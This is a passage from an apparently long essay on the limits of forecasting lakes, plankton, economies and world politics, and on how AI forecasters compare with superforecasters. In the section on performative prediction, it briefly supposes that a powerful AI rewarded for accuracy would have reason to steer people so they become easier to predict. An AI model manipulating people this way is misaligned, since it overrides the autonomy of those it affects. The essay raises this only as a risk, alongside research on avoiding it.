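Their preferred method uses several past counts in place of the missing data on weasels, as Takens's theorem allows. It fits a simple rule around each point in the record to predict what came next. It then combines these rules to calculate whether a small difference between two populations would grow or shrink. Because the calculation uses the fitted rules and not the scatter around them, noise is less likely to be mistaken for chaos.

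The researchers tested six methods of detecting chaos on simulated populations whose true behaviour they knew, using records as short and noisy as real ones. Their preferred method missed 29 per cent of the chaotic populations and wrongly classed 4 per cent of the others as chaotic. A method that only measures how fast similar states draw apart wrongly classed 66 per cent of the non-chaotic populations as chaotic. The Baltic plankton team used this method for its first set of exponents, so its second calculation, from the fitted network, is much stronger evidence.

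If the same error rates applied to wild populations, the true share of chaotic records would be

$$\frac{0.34-0.04}{0.71-0.04} \approx 0.45.$$

Nobody knows whether they apply. The records are also not independent of one another, since 33 of the 34 plankton records came from one place. When the researchers treated each of the 57 locations as one system, they classed only 21 per cent as chaotic. Chaos is therefore far from rare, but its frequency is quite uncertain.

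The share varied greatly between groups:

| Group | Records classed as chaotic |
|---|---|
| Plant plankton | 81% |
| Animal plankton | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fish | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

Short records may explain part of this pattern. Thirty yearly counts cover many generations of an insect but only a few of a large mammal, and chaos is hard to detect over so few. Of the chaotic records, 42 per cent no longer looked chaotic when cut to their last 30 counts.

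Errors also grow more slowly in larger species. Among chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass, so forecast errors take about ten times as long to grow for a 20 kg animal as for a 20 mg one. If plankton can be predicted a few weeks ahead, a large fish could be predictable many months or years ahead.

Chaotic populations were slightly easier to predict over one time step than the others. This makes sense because a chaotic population follows rules that a forecaster can learn, while random fluctuations can't be predicted even a year ahead.

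### Forecasts made before the data existed

A model fitted to an old record can seem more accurate than it is, so the fairest test is to publish forecasts before anyone takes the measurements. Ecologists were slow to do this. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) note in *The ecological forecast horizon revisited* that ecologists still rarely report how far ahead their forecasts can be trusted. The largest exception is an open contest that uses data from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), a set of monitored sites across the United States. Since 2021 its organisers have compared forecasts with observations more than 93 million times, according to the Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *2025 EFI Annual Report* (2026).

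Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, analysed forecasts that teams submitted for seven lakes in 2023. Each forecast predicted either surface temperature or dissolved oxygen, which fish need to breathe, over the next 30 days. A forecast counted as skilful if it beat the historical average for the date. Only 10 of the 29 temperature models and 6 of the 15 oxygen models in the comparison were skilful over the whole month. Those six oxygen models beat the average by no more than 0.08 milligrams per litre.

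Of the ten successful temperature models, only XGBoost beat the historical average at every lead time:

| Temperature forecasts | Lead time at which skill vanished |
|---|---|
| Ten best models, on average | 15 to 25 days |
| Best physical model | about 19 days |
| XGBoost, a machine-learning model | still skilful at 30 days |
| Ten best models at Toolik Lake, Alaska | about 18 days |
| Ten best models at two lakes in North Dakota | still skilful at 30 days |
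| Ten best models at the other four lakes | 12 days or less |

The good results in North Dakota are partly due to comparing the forecasts with a historical average that was a poor guide in 2023. Both lakes were unusually warm that year, especially in May and June. A forecast horizon measured against an average can grow longer because the average has become less accurate, even if the forecasts haven't improved.

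Nine of the ten best models used forecasts of air temperature. Physical models, which calculate how heat enters and leaves the water, were the most accurate for the first ten days, then became less accurate as the weather forecasts they relied on did. The best physical model ranked first with data assimilation, which uses measurements to update the model's estimate of the lake's current state, and second without it. This suggests that knowing the lake's current state accurately mattered less than knowing the future weather, though Olsson and colleagues had not yet measured how much of the decline in accuracy was due to the weather.

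The historical average did even better in a contest to predict how green eight deciduous forests would look to fixed cameras each day in spring. *Predicting Spring Phenology in Deciduous Broadleaf Forests* (Wheeler, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) compared 192,536 predictions from 18 models. The models based on the average for the date had the highest skill overall. The others were weakest when teams submitted forecasts close to the time the buds opened, when a forecast of spring would be most useful.

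One of the entrants, Song, Bhat and colleagues (2024), included Munch, who also worked on the survey of chaos. Their model learned from the data how greenness depended on its own recent values and on outside conditions. It did best among models of that type, but several simpler models beat it. Leaves follow much the same seasonal pattern every year, so the date alone predicts most of the greenness, and a more complex model can add little.

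Reported gains are larger for newer machine-learning systems, but these are usually compared with weaker methods. *EcoCast* (2025) uses a year of satellite images and climate data to predict where five African bird species will occur in the following month. It beat an older method by 34 points on a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100. But the older method used only data on conditions that stay the same all year, so some of the gain may come from seasonal information. Comparing *EcoCast* with predictions based on the same month in earlier years would have been a harder test.

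*FLUXtrapolation* (2026) tests how well models predict ecosystem fluxes, such as the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air, at times, places and temperatures outside their training data. In one comparison on new dates, a neural network's error for hourly values was less than half that of a constant prediction. For year-to-year differences, its error was 0.11, against 0.13 for the constant prediction. The network captured the daily and seasonal cycles well but little of the year-to-year change. Techniques designed for unfamiliar conditions scored almost the same as an ordinary network.

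### Which limits a better forecaster could move

One way to judge how much a forecast could still improve is to compare its error with how orderly the record looks. Pennekamp and colleagues (2019) did this for 461 ecological records, treating a record as more orderly when its patterns of rises and falls were less varied. More orderly records generally had smaller forecast errors, and exceptions were related to the quality of the data. The measure is a rough guide at best. In a study of two lakes presented at the August 2026 conference of the Ecological Forecasting Initiative (2026), Borrelli and Rose found that one lake's records often looked more predictable than the other's, yet forecasts for both were about equally good.

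Sparse counts are the limit on prediction that more sensors would ease most. Rogers and her colleagues found only 172 records long and reliable enough to reveal any chaos in a database of 4,471 population records. Most of those 172 had one count a year. Even the number of species in a region can be uncertain. Wightman, Leung and Pollock reported at the same conference that estimates for Canada differed by a factor of up to 2.7 depending on how researchers corrected for uneven sampling, with the largest disagreements in the north.

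Cameras and automatic samplers could fill many of these gaps, and an advanced AI could identify the species in the images and decide where to look next. It could also find better equations, which the plankton work suggests would help sooner than more accurate counts. But a population that breeds once a year would still provide data on only one new generation a year, however many sensors were used.

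When an ecosystem follows the weather, how far ahead it can be forecast depends on how far ahead the weather can be. Extending weather forecasts from their present range to the two-week limit might therefore add several days to forecasts of lake temperature. Beyond that, a forecaster has to rely on what the ecosystem carries over from the past, such as heat stored in deep water or the age of the trees in a forest.

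Evolution causes a different problem by changing the rules that a model has learned. The Baltic plankton record covered hundreds to thousands of generations, long enough for the species to evolve. Evolution and chaos can also drive each other. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* describes two strains of *E. coli* grown together in cultures split from a single parent culture, and reports evidence that chaotic growth within each day caused large swings in the strains' relative abundance. In the model of *A phase transition induces chaos in a predator-prey ecosystem*, an evolving trait causes the chaos. Genetic sequencing can reveal which variants are already present and spreading, and a superintelligence might predict how they will compete, but which mutation will appear next is largely a matter of chance.

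Any method that learns from records has the most difficulty with species and conditions that have no precedent. During an epidemic that began around 2005, the mountain pine beetle crossed the Rocky Mountains from British Columbia into Alberta. The mountains had been a natural barrier until then, so foresters had little experience of how the beetle would spread there. Climate change creates the same difficulty more gradually by moving ecosystems outside their recorded temperature range.

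Greater intelligence does not automatically overcome this. In another study presented at the 2026 conference, Keller and colleagues modelled salmon, sea mammals and the Pacific lamprey, an eel-like fish, in the Columbia River Basin. The lamprey is a parasite of salmon but also protects them, because sea mammals eat lampreys instead. Several versions of the model fitted the data equally well because they disagreed only about conditions nobody had observed, yet they led to very different advice for managers. Further analysis of the same data could not show which version was right.

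The lakes in North Dakota were also outside their usual range, but the physical models still worked because heat moves through warm and cold water by the same laws. Ecologists would need similarly dependable laws about how species feed, breed and compete. An AI could look for them by experiment, such as by warming hundreds of tanks or adding a new predator to some of them. Each experiment would have to last several generations of the organisms being studied, which means weeks for plankton and centuries for most forest trees.

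## Economies, and forecasts that change what they predict

Economists have longer and more regular records than most ecologists, but their forecasts also stop being useful within a few months to a year. This is partly due to familiar problems such as poor models and missing measurements. People also hear economic forecasts and act on them, which can change the outcome, a problem that hardly arises in forecasting weather or insects.

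### The horizon for growth and inflation

As with lake temperatures, the forecast to beat is the long-run average. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast uninformative when the variance of its errors is no smaller than the variance of the quantity itself. The share of the variation that a forecast explains $h$ quarters ahead is

$$R^2(h) = 1-\frac{\operatorname{var}(e_h)}{\operatorname{var}(y)},$$

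where $y$ is the actual growth rate and $e_h$ is the forecast's error. Suppose that quarterly growth typically differs from its average by 0.6 percentage points. A forecast with a typical error of 0.5 points explains $1-0.25/0.36$, or 31 per cent, of the variation. Once the typical error reaches 0.6 points, it explains nothing.

Breitung and Knüppel start with forecasts for the current quarter and move ahead one quarter at a time, until the forecasts no longer beat the average by more than luck could explain. In a second version of the test, they stop when forecasts and outcomes are no longer clearly correlated. They applied both versions to the average forecast of a panel of professionals for seven large economies and the euro area, from 1996 to 2016. The median horizons, in quarters, were:

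| | Beats the average | Correlates with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth of GDP | 1.5 | 2 |
| Yearly rise in consumer prices | 3 | 3 |
| Quarterly growth of consumer spending | 0.5 | 3 |
| Quarterly change in the three-month interest rate | 2 | 2 |

The result for prices is less impressive than it looks, because the yearly rise three quarters from now includes the price changes of the current quarter, which forecasters already partly know. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of the main economic variables contain little information beyond two to four quarters ahead. These limits are practical ones, and they warn that their tests can miss weak skill in a short record and that a better method might forecast further ahead.

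Meteorologists seldom publish forecasts beyond the point where they stop being more accurate than the historical average. According to the Bank of Canada's *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, economists often publish forecasts that extend far beyond that point.

### Recessions that forecasters missed

An average horizon can hide how badly forecasts do when they matter most. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the consensus of private forecasters with actual outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 country-years without one.

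| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Counting this way is a little unfair to forecasters, because they published a single growth figure and not a probability. A forecaster who sees a 40 per cent chance that the economy will shrink by 2 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that it will grow by 3 per cent, will forecast growth of 1 per cent. If a recession follows, it counts as missed. But in the April before a recession, the average forecast was about 3 per cent growth, close to the forecast for an ordinary year, so most forecasters saw hardly any sign of trouble.

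The International Monetary Fund did no better than the private forecasters. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) cites the economist Andrew Brigden's finding that the Fund had predicted only four of 469 downturns by the spring of the year before.

An and colleagues found that forecasters miss booms as well as recessions, which suggests that they mostly lack information. They may also keep quiet about a recession they expect, because a false alarm would hurt them more than a mistake that everyone else makes too. They revise their forecasts slowly, in small steps in the same direction. A machine that took in each piece of news immediately could gain some months of warning, though it would still have to wait for the news.

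### Testing AI without letting it remember the answer

A language model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis can "forecast" it from memory. Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether this works. In one prompt, the date is May 2005. The model receives the latest figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and has to predict the interest rate a year later without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and cutoff, but the stated date is far in the future. A model that ignored later events would make the same forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did.

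High accuracy on old data is poor evidence that a language model can forecast, because the model may have memorized the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often recalled past economic figures almost exactly, even when the researchers masked information or told it not to use data from after a cutoff date.

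*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing models only on figures that were still unpublished. Four AI models with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until the official release, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. The scoring weighted each indicator by how strongly surprises in it move share prices. A score of 0 matches the consensus of professional economists, and 1 is perfect. The best model, GPT-5, effectively tied with the economists at 0.004, and the other three scored somewhat lower. The models did well on production and housing, but worse than the economists on inflation.

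In July and August 2026, a team of agents built on one of the weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.020, while a single agent scored −0.080. The team departed less from the consensus and was right about the direction in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for the single agent. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But these are estimates for a month or quarter that is nearly or already over. Like data assimilation, they improve knowledge of the present state, but they don't show whether AI can forecast growth a year ahead.

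Forecasting further ahead is difficult partly because the records are short. Seventy-five years of quarterly figures amount to only 300 readings. Chib, Tan and Zhang (*Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, 2025) used an economic model to generate millions of artificial histories, then trained a neural network on a mixture of these and real data. The network's forecasts were at least as good as those of a standard statistical model. Jetwiriyanon and Susnjak (*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025) found that general forecasting models can match or beat classical ones and recover faster after a sudden shock, though the shock still spoils their forecasts. *LGB+* (2026) reports that professional forecasters keep an edge over purely statistical methods when policy shifts change how the economy behaves, because they can use judgement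 and the latest news.

### Chaos or shocks?

Chaos could explain such short horizons, but the evidence for it in economic data conflicts. A chaotic economy could swing between boom and slump through its own rules alone, as May's insect populations do. Economists began looking for chaos in the 1980s, and *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* (Barnett and Serletis, 1998) reviews the results. Barnett and Chen reported chaos in measures of the US money supply, and another team confirmed it, but critics questioned nearly all the published tests. Other researchers found no chaos in US, Canadian or international economic data. In financial markets, one study found signs of chaos in two of seven black-market exchange rates in Eastern Europe. Another found none in the four main stock indices, using prices recorded as often as every 15 seconds.

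More recent tests give some evidence against chaos. In *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* (2003), Shintani and Linton estimated Lyapunov exponents for the output of several countries, and in many cases they could reject the hypothesis that the exponent was positive, as chaos would require. They reached a similar result for daily share returns in *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents* (2003).

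These tests can detect only low-dimensional chaos, which involves a few active variables. With more variables, chaos looks the same as random noise. By a rule that Barnett and Serletis quote, the number of active variables has to be well below $2\log_{10}N$ for a record of $N$ readings. That limit is about 5 for 300 quarterly figures and 6.8 for ten years of daily prices, or some 2,500 readings. Frank and Stengos studied roughly that many gold and silver prices and estimated between six and seven active variables, which is too close to the limit to be convincing. Even a convincing result would not show that the economy itself is chaotic, since chaotic weather could affect economic data through harvests.

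A horizon of two quarters doesn't require chaos at all. Let $y_t$ be the amount by which growth in quarter $t$ differs from its average, and suppose that half of it carries over to the next quarter:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + u_{t+1}.$$

Here $u$ is a shock nobody can know in advance, such as a strike or a jump in the oil price. An error in the starting value halves every quarter, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow. But the effect of today's growth also halves every quarter, while new shocks keep arriving. Even a forecaster who knew the equation and today's growth exactly would explain only 25 per cent of the variation in growth one quarter ahead, 6 per cent two quarters ahead and 1.6 per cent three quarters ahead.

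If the economy is chaotic, a superintelligence could keep extending its forecasts by measuring the economy better. If shocks drive the economy, even perfect measurement of today's growth would help it forecast only a short way ahead, and to see further it would have to foresee the shocks themselves.

Some economic shocks are foreseeable because people plan them. Governments usually announce large changes to value-added tax well in advance. Breitung and Knüppel first excluded the periods when Japan made such changes. When they included those periods, the forecast horizon for Japanese inflation and consumer spending rose to at least six quarters. Many other plans already exist but are not public, such as those in companies' order books or draft budgets. An AI with access to them could forecast further ahead than any economist can now. But it could not read plans that don't exist yet, and to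 predict a shock from an epidemic or a drought, it would have to predict the epidemic or drought itself.

This explanation fits the evidence better than low-dimensional chaos does. It accounts for the short horizon, the missed recessions and the effect of announced taxes, although nobody has ruled out chaos with many variables.

### A forecast that breaks a bank

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economics and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

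Suppose a sound bank has 100 depositors. It has lent out most of their money and keeps enough cash to repay 30 of them, so it fails if more than 30 withdraw on the same day. On any day, five need cash for ordinary reasons, and another five never react to news. Each of the other 90 will withdraw if they expect enough people to do the same. For the most nervous, enough is just over 20 withdrawals, and for the calmest it is 80, with the rest spread evenly in between.

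A respected forecaster now publishes the number of withdrawals to expect, $f$, and everybody believes it. For forecasts between 20 and 80, the number who actually withdraw is

$$R(f) = 5 + 1.5\,(f-20).$$

Below that range it stays at 5, and above it at 95.

| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | survives |
| 30 | 20 | survives |
| 40 | 35 | fails |
| 50 | 50 | fails |
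| 60 | 65 | fails |
| 95 | 95 | fails |

The forecasts of 95 and 5 are both exactly right, but the first ruins a sound bank, while the bank stays open under the second. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

Learning from experience does not reliably lead to the better forecast. A forecaster working through a long row of identical banks might predict for each bank what happened at the previous one. If the first forecast is 45, the next ones are 42.5, 38.75 and so on down to 5. If the first is 55, they rise through 57.5 and 61.25 to 95. The forecaster ends up perfectly accurate in both cases.

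Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Trackers cause bank runs. Drivers who want an empty road are hermits, and their reactions make forecasts self-defeating. Suppose that 1,000 drivers can take either a coast road or a motorway, and that a forecast of $f$ cars on the coast road leads $900-0.8f$ drivers to choose it. If a traffic service predicts 200 cars on the coast road, 740 drivers take it.

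### Forecasts that stay true

Even on the coast road, one forecast comes true. If the service predicts 500 cars, then $900-0.8\times500=500$ drivers take the road. Grunberg and Modigliani used this idea to answer Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

The proof uses a scale from 0 to 1 for both the forecast $f$ and the outcome $R(f)$. At $f=0$ the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at $f=1$ it can't be higher. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap between outcome and forecast must be zero for at least one forecast on the scale. There $R(f)=f$, so the forecast stays true after publication.

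Palacio-Vera points out that to find that forecast, the forecaster has to know the whole function $R$, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the problem to a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Continuity can also fail. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think people's reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. Individual jumps often average out in a large crowd, such as the bank's depositors, but a single decision-maker's reaction may still jump. Suppose a weak bank will fail unless the government rescues it, and the government steps in only if the published chance of failure is at least 50 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent or more leads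 to a rescue and a lower one leads to failure, so no published probability can match the outcome.

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied the same feedback in machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a model. When the model forecasts a single number and is scored by squared error, it is enough that any change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount. The coast road meets this condition because each extra car in the forecast reduces actual traffic by 0.8 of a car. Starting from 200, repeated forecasts there go to 740, 308 and 654, and eventually settle at 500. The bank does not meet the condition near its middle forecast of 50, where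 each extra withdrawal in the forecast adds 1.5 actual withdrawals, so repeated forecasts move away from 50. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning from new data also reaches stable predictions.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose at random between predictions. For a series of weak banks, the forecaster could publish 49 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half. The government then rescues half of the banks and the rest fail, so the average forecast of 50 per cent is correct but almost useless to a depositor. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass very strict tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

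Accuracy is therefore a poor goal for a forecaster with influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce errors: *learning*, which means predicting people better as they are, and *steering*, which means changing them to make them easier to predict. A powerful AI rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to steer. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers training methods under which an AI makes predictions that come true but does not choose among them to suit its own aims. The prediction it reaches then depends on where its search begins. In the bank example, a search that starts at 55 would still end in a run.

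### Why old patterns fail under new policies

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that past data can be a poor guide to choosing a policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so if the government changes its policy, they change their behaviour, and patterns in the old data may disappear. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose that output rises by half a per cent for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. For decades people have expected 2 per cent inflation, and the actual rate has varied between 1 and 3. In the record, one more point of inflation always goes with half a per cent more output. A government relying on this pattern might raise inflation to 6 per cent permanently, hoping for 2 per cent more output.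 But people soon come to expect 6 per cent, and the gain disappears.

A superintelligence that only looked for patterns in the old record would make the same mistake, however well it fitted the data. To avoid this, it would need a model of how people form expectations and respond to them. Economists already build such models, and Chib and colleagues used one to generate their artificial histories. A better reasoner could probably improve these models a great deal, because psychology, surveys and small policy experiments provide evidence about how people adapt. The critique is therefore a bigger obstacle to simple pattern-finding than to intelligence.

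### Competing with other forecasters

In financial markets, a good forecast can destroy itself within seconds. If traders learn that a share now selling for £100 will be worth £110 tomorrow, they buy it today until the price is close to £110. The predicted rise has then already happened. In the simplest version of the theory that Barnett and Serletis review, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price:

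$$E(x_{t+1}\mid \Omega_t) = x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is today's price and $\Omega_t$ is everything the market knows today. Such prices are hard to predict because so many people have already tried. The company behind the share may be quite predictable.

This can't be entirely true, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980. If prices already contained all available information, nobody could earn anything by collecting it, so nobody would bother, and prices would stop containing it. Some predictable profit must remain to pay for the research. Suppose research costs each trading firm £1 million a year, and firms can earn £10 million a year in total from the market's mistakes. Ten firms can then share the £10 million and break even. If AI cuts the cost of the same research to £10,000, many more firms can afford it, and they will compete until the remaining profits are far smaller. Barnett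 and Serletis note that returns are predictable to some degree, though part of the predictable return may be a reward for taking risks.

The first trader with a superintelligence could make a fortune, because its rivals would still be slower and less accurate. Once its rivals all had one too, the advantage would mostly disappear. Even before then, the size of its trades would limit its profits. If it tried to buy a billion pounds' worth of a share it expected to rise, its own orders would push up the price before it had finished.

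Outside markets, rivals of equal ability can make prediction impossible, however intelligent they are. Suppose that one AI can guard only one of two warehouses each night, and another AI wants to rob whichever is unguarded. If the guard could work out the robber's choice, the robber could work that out too and go to the other warehouse. The robber's best plan is to choose at random, for example by flipping a physical coin. The guard will then be right half the time, even if both AIs become a thousand times more intelligent. Only new information, such as footage from a camera on the road, would help the guard. But a human robber would probably fall into habits that the guard could learn.

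A powerful AI also has to predict its own behaviour. If it managed a large part of an economy, it could not forecast next year's output without knowing what it would decide next year, and those decisions would depend on news that had not yet arrived. Committing to a plan would make forecasting easier but leave the AI less free to react to the news.

Influence can also make a system more predictable. In the bank example, an AI in charge of a central bank could promise to lend cash to any sound bank that needed it. If people believed the promise, the nervous depositors would have no reason to withdraw their money, and the forecast of five withdrawals would come true.

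## How much better forecasters do on human affairs

People have no equations for predicting things like whether a government will fall by June, and often no long record of past data, so they rely on judgement. Forecasting tournaments have scored huge numbers of these judgements, first from people and more recently from AI systems. The results are the most direct evidence on whether more capable forecasters can predict human affairs further ahead.

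### The Brier score

Most tournaments use the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If $f$ is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(f-o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a president will leave office by June. If the president leaves, the score is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. If not, it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A forecaster who says 80 per cent on many questions, and is right on 80 per cent of them, will average $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64 = 0.16$. Overstating the chance as 95 per cent on the same questions would worsen the average to 0.18. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

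Even a perfect forecaster could not always score 0. If an event has a probability $p$ given everything anyone could know beforehand, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

Skill can reduce only the second term. Nobody knows $p$ for a real election or war, so we can't tell from a good score how much forecasters could still improve.

Some studies, including *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), add the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the score. All scores below use the 0-to-1 scale.

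### The best human forecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world politics, most of them about events between a month and a year away. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team's combined forecasts had 60 per cent less error than the official control group's in the first year and 78 per cent less in the second. They also did 25 to 30 per cent better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

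Each year the team picked the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers, whom it called *superforecasters*. In the first year their scores averaged 0.125, against 0.185 for the other volunteers, according to Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). About 70 per cent of them kept their status from one year to the next, so their accuracy was not mostly luck.

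Intelligence was part of the reason. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of the tournament. But the best forecasters also knew more about politics, were more open-minded, and spent more time on each question. An hour of training in probability improved accuracy in all four years.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. On these questions, skill at least tripled how far ahead people could forecast with the same accuracy. The tournament was too short to show how quickly that advantage shrinks over longer periods. Kokotajlo describes world politics as somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

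Tetlock's earlier study, which ran from 1987 to 2003, is the usual evidence for a hard limit on prediction, but its experts cannot have been at that limit, because simple statistical rules beat every group of them. The experts predicted long-term political events no better than attentive newspaper readers did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that the task was impossible. They asked how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. That is a good argument against predicting particular leaders a lifetime ahead.

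### Where AI forecasters stand

A language model may already have read the answer to an old question, as in the economic tests. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. It issues new questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest come from regularly updated records, such as the number of protests in a country, and cover eight dates between a week and ten years away.

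In the first round, in 2024, the median forecast from superforecasters scored 0.076, the median from the general public scored 0.096, and the best AI model scored 0.130. The gap has narrowed since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. It estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. In early 2026 the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November.

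A little earlier, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the best AI's error on those questions was still about 50 per cent larger than the superforecasters' error.

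But the human results in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

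*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much AI systems add to the market prices they are given. It compares 527 entries with the market on settled questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models did little better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent when they were not given the market price. They improved greatly when they were given it, but would still have done better by copying it.

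The forecasting site Metaculus provides a fairer race. Its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question that turns out to be yes, the score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professional team's probability}}.$$

A score of $-20$ therefore means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages for a team of the ten best bots:

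| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual professionals may still be slightly ahead, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. In the spring, nine of the top ten places would have gone to professionals.

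Claims that AI is already well ahead rest on weaker evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but traders who lose money are less likely to publicise their results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made an earlier claim of parity, using questions that were already settled. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that leaked answers affected 1.65 per cent of that system's search results. The system's lead over superforecasters was only 0.003, so even a small leak could matter.

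Judging by the results in late 2026, AI therefore seems to forecast as accurately as the best human teams on questions that mostly resolve within months. That makes it more accurate than the general public, and probably more accurate than many professional analysts.

### Does more ability still help?

More reasoning still improves forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot that reasoned more won in every pair, and with GPT-5.1 the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points. All the pairs answered the same questions, so the eight results aren't fully independent.

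AI forecasters can also be far more thorough than people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with the company that built the agent, but a year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

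There is no clear sign yet that accuracy has levelled off. Scores on ForecastBench were still improving in July 2026. At Metaculus, the bots' gain between spring and summer was not statistically significant. This could be the start of a plateau, but the spring comparison used only 99 questions and had a margin of error of 3.6 points either way, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

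Results by lead time are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues give these Brier scores from 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the best models:

| Lead time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| 30 days | 0.163 | 0.121 |
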